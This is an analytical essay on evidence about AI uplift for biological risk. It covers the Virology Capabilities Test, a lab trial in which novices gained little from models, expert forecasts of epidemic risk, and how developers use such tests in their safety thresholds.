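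Missing manual skill is not the whole explanation, because models helped more with cell culture than with molecular cloning, which is less hands-on. Cell culture depends heavily on practical skills that people usually learn from a mentor, while cloning includes a good deal of desk work, such as choosing the right materials from a list. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that models would raise success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%, but at cell culture only from 53% to 58%. In the trial, people with models did 14 points better at cell culture than people without them, and slightly worse at cloning.

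The transcripts suggest why the models helped less than forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues found that models gave useful step-by-step guidance for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. People with access to models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This is consistent with UK AISI's 2025 tests, in which models could find the pieces needed for a cloning design but struggled to complete the whole design.

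SecureBio built the VCT, so it has some interest in showing that the trial doesn't undermine its warnings. But the finding isn't favorable to the models, and it agrees with what the trial's researchers had reported months earlier.

Wrong advice also partly explains the apparent conflict with the VCT. o3 scored twice the virologists' average on that test but still got more than half of the questions wrong. A beginner needs every step of a long procedure to be right, so these errors may matter more than o3's lead over the virologists.

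### Experts and novices

Another difference is that experts wrote the VCT's questions, while novices in the trial had to write their own. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They think this could be why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI systems in other projects while the novices in the trial gained so little.

The computer-based study gives mixed support. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, against 10.4% for novices without them and 31.0% for experts. Lack of training did not stop them from using the models' good answers. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, however, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5% and about half of the 49.2% that a model scored alone, so much of the models' ability did not carry over to the novices' answers. Of the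 study's tests with an expert baseline, this one is probably the closest to the trial's cloning task.

Novices were also poor judges of when they were right. Those with access to models were correct about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. A wrong answer given with confidence loses one point on a test, but in a laboratory it could waste several days, because a person may discover the mistake only when the experiment fails.

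One of the study's tests showed no benefit from models. Participants worked on a long virology problem, and all of them received the published paper it was based on. Those without models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers think that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where models might have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Still, the result suggests that how much models help depends on what the comparison group already has. In the trial, the internet group had videos and online textbooks.

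If inexperience was the main obstacle, people with some training should gain more from models at the bench than novices do. The trial couldn't test this because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience. Within that narrow range, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that researchers should begin piloting studies of experts now. He expects such studies to be much harder to run, partly because it is difficult to recruit experts and to define success at novel research.

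### Knowing and asking

Users may also fail to ask a model the right question, even when it could answer correctly. VCT questions already contain the relevant details, but participants in the trial had to pick these out themselves.

Many participants with access to models used them poorly, and some barely used them. About two-thirds of VCT questions include an image, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image during the eight weeks. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

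Showing the models more pictures might not have made much difference at the time. UK AISI found that models' advice on laboratory images was far worse than a PhD student's until mid-2025, when models first outperformed experts on its image tests. The trial began in late June, so its participants had the first models that could give good advice on such images.

Neither the amount participants used the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. In UK AISI's internal laboratory studies, by contrast, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, though AISI gives no success rates for those studies. Both findings are hard to interpret because people choose how much to use a model, and may ask more questions either because they are struggling or because they are keen.

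A better test of the idea removes the human user. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. Each of the 20 tasks was graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria taken from the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

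This is fairly direct evidence that having knowledge is different from knowing what to ask, and that novices aren't the only ones who have this problem. Agents in September 2026 still had trouble noticing what mattered in a large set of records when nobody pointed it out. The study has several limits. It comes from a company, Gamow Labs, each agent attempted each task only once, and the researchers reworked tasks that proved too easy, which lowers scores. Also, a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only sensible one.

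OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes the related criticism that many existing benchmarks use charts and images scientists selected for publication, while ordinary laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. To address this, OpenAI built 100 routine tasks from raw experimental data. The criticism applies less to the VCT, which drew on real failed experiments, though its questions are still tidied up.

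If participants had trouble prompting the models, the trial may understate what models can do for a determined user with months to learn. Righetti takes this possibility seriously, and adds that third parties may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In other ways, success was easier in the trial than it would be outside, because participants had a working laboratory with all the materials and did not have to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Righetti thinks no one yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

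Wrong advice and poor questions together explain more of the trial's result than a lack of manual skill does. The cloning task is the strongest evidence for this, since the models had a clear opportunity to help and often got the answer wrong. The forecasters would have needed to foresee that models could beat virologists on the VCT and still fail at choosing materials from a list, which they could not have inferred from the published scores.

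### Forecasts for a repeat

Parry and colleagues also asked what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Once they knew the 2025 result, most respondents lowered their forecasts for the group with models. The median forecast was a 7% success rate for a repeat in 2026, rising gradually to 11% for one in 2030. Respondents expected less from the models of 2030 than they had expected from those of mid-2025. Their forecasts of a large outbreak fell only slightly.

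The new forecasts stayed very close to the result the respondents had just seen. The middle half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, which in a group of 77 people can only mean five successes, one more than in 2025. But even if the true success rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce anything from two to ten successes.

The forecasters were sensible to move towards the measured result after such a large miss, but they may have overcorrected, given how fast the models were changing. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one of their examples, a 2026 model recommends the correct materials for cloning where a 2025 model did not. A 2026 group of novices should do noticeably better than 7% if wrong advice held the earlier group back, but 7% could be about right if the novices mainly lacked time and practice.

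A repeat of the same size might not settle this, because the difference from the internet group would again be too small to be statistically significant unless many more than 7% of the people with models succeeded. More participants, a longer trial or a closer look at the intermediate steps would all help. Looking at the intermediate steps would be easiest, since people with models did fairly consistently better on them even in 2025.

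Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial, and Righetti has argued for running such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, while he estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million. He considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. Companies also release models much faster than such trials can test them, and four new frontier models came out during the first trial.

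As of early November 2026, no one appears to have reported results from repeating the trial with newer models. The analysis by SecureBio and RAND comes closest to an update, but it compares models' advice without testing new participants in a laboratory.

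## What the passed threshold implies for estimates of epidemic risk

In FRI's 2025 survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models matched the best virology team. A model has now matched that team. Whether 1.5% is the experts' current estimate depends on how they imagined that condition and on what people estimated after models had met it.

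Both probabilities are small, but such an epidemic would kill many people. At 100,000 deaths, the minimum that counts, the extra 1.2 percentage points come to 1,200 expected deaths a year. The number would be higher for larger epidemics.

Matching the virologists was one of several AI capabilities that raised the median estimate of epidemic risk to 1.5%, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute says the superforecasters' results were similar.

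The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce live influenza virus, slightly below the 1.5% for the VCT scenario. That order is surprising because producing live virus looks more dangerous than a good score on a written test. If the same experts answered both questions, some of them probably rated the influenza scenario as less risky, since its median could not have been lower if they had all rated it at least as risky. They may have reasoned that influenza is only one virus, while a model that beats virologists could help with many. Or they may have raised their starting estimate severalfold in both scenarios without drawing fine distinctions, which is understandable with probabilities this small. Either way, 1.5% is best read as "several times higher than the starting estimate" and not as a precise figure.

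### The forecasts with safeguards

The median expert's estimate of epidemic risk fell from 1.25% in the influenza scenario to 0.4% with protections on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the scenario's 0.95-percentage-point increase over the 0.3% baseline.

The reduced risk of 0.4% covers every human-caused epidemic, including those in which AI plays no part, although TIME described it as the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic. AI also probably accounts for more of the experts' 0.4% than the difference from their 0.3% baseline suggests. Screening DNA orders would hinder people who never use a language model, so it should lower the baseline too. If it cut the baseline to 0.2%, AI would account for half of the remaining risk.

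The safeguards in the question were also fairly demanding, and FRI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* memo lists keeping the most capable models proprietary as one of them. When TIME covered the study in July 2025, no law required DNA synthesis companies to screen what they made. Nikki Teran, who interviewed 21 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in late 2025, found that developers' own safeguards were voluntary and followed no common standard (Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*). Companies such as Reflection also release capable models for anyone to download. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't describe the world after o3's result, and it depends on the safeguards working about as well as the respondents imagined.

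### "Five times more likely"

TIME headlined its story "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The first sentence compared the risk with that of "just a year ago", and Perrigo (2025) repeated the comparison in *In the Loop* in the print magazine at the end of July.

The survey's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are both for 2028. The first makes no assumption about AI, and the second assumes that models had matched the virologists by early 2026. The survey has no estimate for a year ago, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much the risk rose between 2024 and 2025. Someone could accept the 1.5% and still think that the risk had barely changed by July 2025, because people would need time to find out what the models could do and to act on it.

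TIME cautioned that very rare events are especially hard to forecast and that the respondents had misjudged the pace of AI. It also quoted FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, who thought the results pointed to a meaningful increase in risk and called the subject a new area "worth paying attention to". His claim is much weaker than the headline and more defensible.

A fivefold rise in total risk could also mean a larger rise in the part that AI affects. In its later survey, FRI counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as human-caused. If the 2025 respondents did the same, and half of their 0.3% was accidents that language models would not make more likely, then a rise to 1.5% would increase the risk of a deliberate epidemic ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%.

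### What the two numbers imply about each other

A consistent forecaster's 0.3% should already include some allowance for models matching the virologists by early 2026. The overall risk is an average of the risk with the condition and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the condition is:

overall risk = (chance of condition × risk with it) + (chance of no condition × risk without it)

Suppose an expert gave the condition a 5% chance. The first part is 0.05 × 1.5% = 0.075%. That leaves 0.225% for the second part, and dividing by 0.95 gives a risk of about 0.24% without the condition. This expert would think an epidemic is about 6.3 times as likely if models match the team by early 2026 as if they don't.

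The result depends heavily on the chance the expert gave to the condition.

| Chance of the condition | Implied risk without it | Risk with it, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 5.2 |
| 5% | 0.24% | 6.3 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 |
| 20% | 0% | – |

An expert who gave the condition more than a 20% chance could not consistently hold both forecasts, because the risk without it would have to be negative. Most respondents expected the capability after 2030, so they probably thought it unlikely by early 2026. Someone who assumed a constant yearly chance, and a 50% chance that the capability would arrive by the end of 2031, would have put the chance of it arriving by early 2026 at about 12%. That implies a risk of 0.14% without the condition.

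These figures describe a hypothetical expert whose answers all equal the group medians, and real experts may have answered differently. When asked for a baseline, many people also picture the world staying roughly as it is instead of averaging over possible futures. For them, 0.3% was already the risk without the condition, and the ratio was five.

### The condition as a sign of fast progress

A bigger difficulty is that respondents could have raised their forecasts because they took the condition as a sign of fast AI progress in general, even if the condition itself causes no risk.

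An expert might see a 10% chance of fast AI progress and a 90% chance of slow progress, and expect models to match the virologists by early 2026 only if progress is fast. Fast progress would make many things more dangerous, so the expert puts the epidemic risk at 1.5% if progress is fast and 0.17% if it is slow. The expert's overall forecast is then 0.3%, and the forecast conditional on models matching the virologists is 1.5%. These are the survey's medians, and the expert could give both forecasts even if they thought troubleshooting advice added nothing to the danger.

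Experts estimate much higher risk when they assume faster AI progress, even if the question doesn't mention virology. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Such events are far larger than the epidemics in the 2025 survey, and the fivefold difference for 2050 matches that survey's only by coincidence.

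Epidemic risk is higher when progress is rapid, whether troubleshooting advice causes the extra risk or is mostly a symptom of that progress. The distinction matters a good deal for safeguards, however, because stopping models from giving the advice should remove much of the extra risk if the advice causes it, but much less if the advice is mostly a symptom.

The condition came true in a weaker form than many respondents probably had in mind. An expert who assumed that the best team would score 80% was imagining an AI system that could do the same. o3 matched the real team while getting more than half of the test wrong, so that expert could fairly say that their 1.5% risk estimate did not yet apply.

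The argument has limits, because AI did progress faster than most forecasters expected on many benchmarks, and models kept improving on the VCT after o3. Part of what experts would have inferred from the condition was therefore also true. An expert who gave the 1.5% estimate sincerely should have raised their estimate of the risk after April 2025, though probably not all the way to 1.5%.

### What a later panel estimated

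The best way to find out would be to ask the same experts again, as FRI planned to do. The closest substitute is Parry and colleagues' survey of 77 people about the laboratory trial. The respondents answered after the VCT results had become public, and their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%.

That is the same figure the 2025 experts gave before anyone knew the result. If the later panel had reasoned as those experts said they would, its median should have been closer to 1.5%. The gap is slightly more surprising because the later question counted outbreaks that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages, and this broader definition should have led to a higher estimate.

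However, the 2025 median comes from biology and biosecurity experts, while 47 of the 77 people on the later panel were superforecasters or virologists. This difference may not explain much, since the superforecasters of 2025 gave answers similar to the experts'. Some of the later panel may not have known the VCT results, or may have doubted that they mattered. Others may have assumed that developers' safeguards would hold. The median expert in 2025 had put the risk with strong safeguards at 0.4%, though few of those safeguards were legally required.

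After the panel learned the trial's results, the median forecast among the 65 people who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median for the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. The change can't be attributed entirely to the trial, because three months had passed and respondents had also seen each other's forecasts. Someone with an unusually high estimate might have lowered it just because most people disagreed.

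Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial in 2026 gave various results. The median forecast rose with the share of novices who succeeded.

| Novices who finish the core tasks in the imagined trial | Outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the second case, only 5% of the internet group succeeds, so models make novices five times as successful, and the risk slightly more than doubles. With ten times as many successes as in the first row, the risk is a little over four times as high. The forecasters evidently thought that an epidemic depends on more than a novice's laboratory skill. They saw the trial's tasks as more closely linked to the ability to make a virus from start to finish than to an outbreak.

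The last row, the later group's estimate for a trial in which half of the novices succeed, is slightly below the 1.5% that the 2025 experts gave for a model that matched the virology team on a test. In the real trial, about one in twenty succeeded. The two groups had different members, so their estimates aren't directly comparable, but the small gap suggests that many of the 2025 experts assumed good answers on a test would lead to good work in a laboratory.

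In the later answers, before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to finish the core tasks, and the median outbreak risk was 0.3%. Yet when forecasters were asked to suppose that 25% would finish, the median risk was 0.7%. Medians from separate questions can come from different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, people probably give a possibility more weight when a survey spells it out than when it is one of many things they vaguely expect. If so, the 2025 experts' 1.5% may have been higher than the estimate they would have reached by reading about o3 in the news.

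### An estimate built from parts

Forecasters can also break the risk into steps and estimate each one. Righetti (2025) did this for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His model covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups, which he calls lone wolves, and leaves out states and accidents.

The model has six parts: how many people there are with various levels of training, what share could make a virus, what share would be stopped, what share would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. Righetti chose values from historical cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other fields, then ran 100,000 simulations to see how the uncertainties combine. He defines an epidemic as an event with more than 10,000 deaths, a lower threshold than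 FRI's.

He then supposed that AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, models raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus from about 1% to 11%. In the second, models help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates satisfactory. He asked 11 reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, for their own estimates.

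| | Current risk per year | After both tests | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 2,000 rising to 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 2,000 rising to 8,000 |

The bracketed ranges are 90% intervals, and they are very wide. The top of Righetti's range for the current risk is higher than his central estimate of the risk with AI.

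In the model, the number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the added people have less training, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to attempt an attack than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. If graduates' success in the laboratory rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year because other obstacles remain.

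Righetti's sevenfold rise and his reviewers' sixfold rise are not independent support for FRI's fivefold one, since FRI helped run his survey and he used data from the 2025 study. More importantly, his condition is much harder to meet. A model could answer every VCT question correctly and still not meet it, because its first test counts graduates who succeed in a laboratory. Active Site's trial used different tasks and found no sign of a ten-point rise. On Righetti's model, the VCT result alone therefore gives no reason to raise the estimate from 0.15% to 1.0%.

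He also compares the rise with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes $100 billion in damages. At a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life, 12,000 extra deaths come to $105 billion, just above that threshold. The reviewers' median rise of 6,000 deaths comes to about $53 billion, well below it. So people who broadly agree about the risk can disagree about whether it counts as severe under a company's rules.

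### Sceptics, alarm and the lack of a record

Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They argued that getting information is an early step, and that someone who has it still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They found no study that linked information from a language model to the later steps. Besides the RAND experiment, they cited one by OpenAI with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, which found no statistically significant gain from access to GPT-4. They also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in most of the studies. Several members of Peppin's team worked for Cohere and one for Mistral, companies that develop language models, so they had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer.

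The VCT result undermines part of this case. Peppin and colleagues quoted a US government commission's view that models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet, but virologists who could search the internet averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialties, about half of o3's score on the whole test. A model can therefore offer troubleshooting help that even specialists struggle to find online. The result doesn't affect the argument about the later steps, and Active Site's trial gives that argument some support. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) took the opposite position to Peppin and colleagues six months after them.

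AI Frontiers went much further than FRI's experts and claimed that publicly available models raise the risk "by orders of magnitude". It reasoned that a few hundred virologists from top programmes used to have the skills, and that hundreds of millions of people can now get them from a chatbot. The size of the increase depends on both numbers. Peppin and colleagues mention estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials, and Righetti puts the number who could make a virus at 89,000. Access to a model with knowledge of virology also doesn't by itself give someone a virologist's skills, as most of the novices in Boston found. If the new group is a million people who are less likely to try, the risk rises by Righetti's factor of seven.

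Past attacks can't settle these disagreements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that computer security experts can consult decades of records about breaches and software flaws, whereas there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks. The paper recommends training in calibration and wider panels that include people who know biological weapons and people who work on defences against them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, calls checking such estimates against reality a key unresolved challenge. Some participants wanted to try language models as stand-ins for human experts, but there is little evidence yet that this works, and the human estimates the models would imitate are uncertain too.

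Waiting to see what happens in 2028 will not help much either in telling whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of no such epidemic that year is 99.7% at the lower risk and 98.5% at the higher one. Over ten years at the same annual risk, the chance of no epidemic is about 97% and 86% respectively, so even a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

### How developers used the result

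AI companies have used the VCT as one piece of evidence when deciding what protections a model needs. Amazon's report *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) includes it in a set of automated tests, with the virologists' score of 22.1% for comparison. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for dangerous capability, however, only if it gives expert-level interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A test score can suggest that a model is approaching this threshold but can't show that the model has crossed it.

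Reflection makes the same distinction in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, describing the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of "end-to-end biological misuse capability". On SecureBio's related test about human pathogens, all the models Reflection compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, against a reference score of 31% for human experts. Since they all exceeded the human expert score, that threshold can no longer help a company decide which of them needs stronger protection.

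*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a version of Anthropic's threshold that a model would cross if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training obtain and deploy such weapons. The threshold contained no number, and the review gave Anthropic 25% on whether its thresholds were quantitative. It argued that thresholds should correspond to the tests a company runs. A verbal threshold lets a company weigh many kinds of evidence together, which is sensible when no single test is decisive, but outsiders then have difficulty telling when a model has crossed it.

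According to Teran, several leading developers have concluded that their models, without safeguards, might be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and have added protections. She cites the VCT as evidence that models perform at expert level, but does not claim that it prompted those decisions. The companies also ran other tests, so it is unclear how much the VCT influenced the decisions.

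On the day the VCT results came out, AI Frontiers argued that companies were starting to set their thresholds so high that real virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, would count as harmless because they score below the best models. It gave no example, but a threshold of 50% on the VCT would be more than double the average virologist's score of 22.1%.

This is a good reason not to treat a score as a measure of danger, but a weaker reason to lower the thresholds to a virologist's level. A virologist who scores 22% also has years of laboratory practice, while a model with the same score can only advise a user, who may have none. A model might therefore need to score well above a virologist before its advice made a beginner as capable as the virologist. How far above is unknown, and the most direct way to find out would be to run laboratory trials with models at several levels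 of performance.
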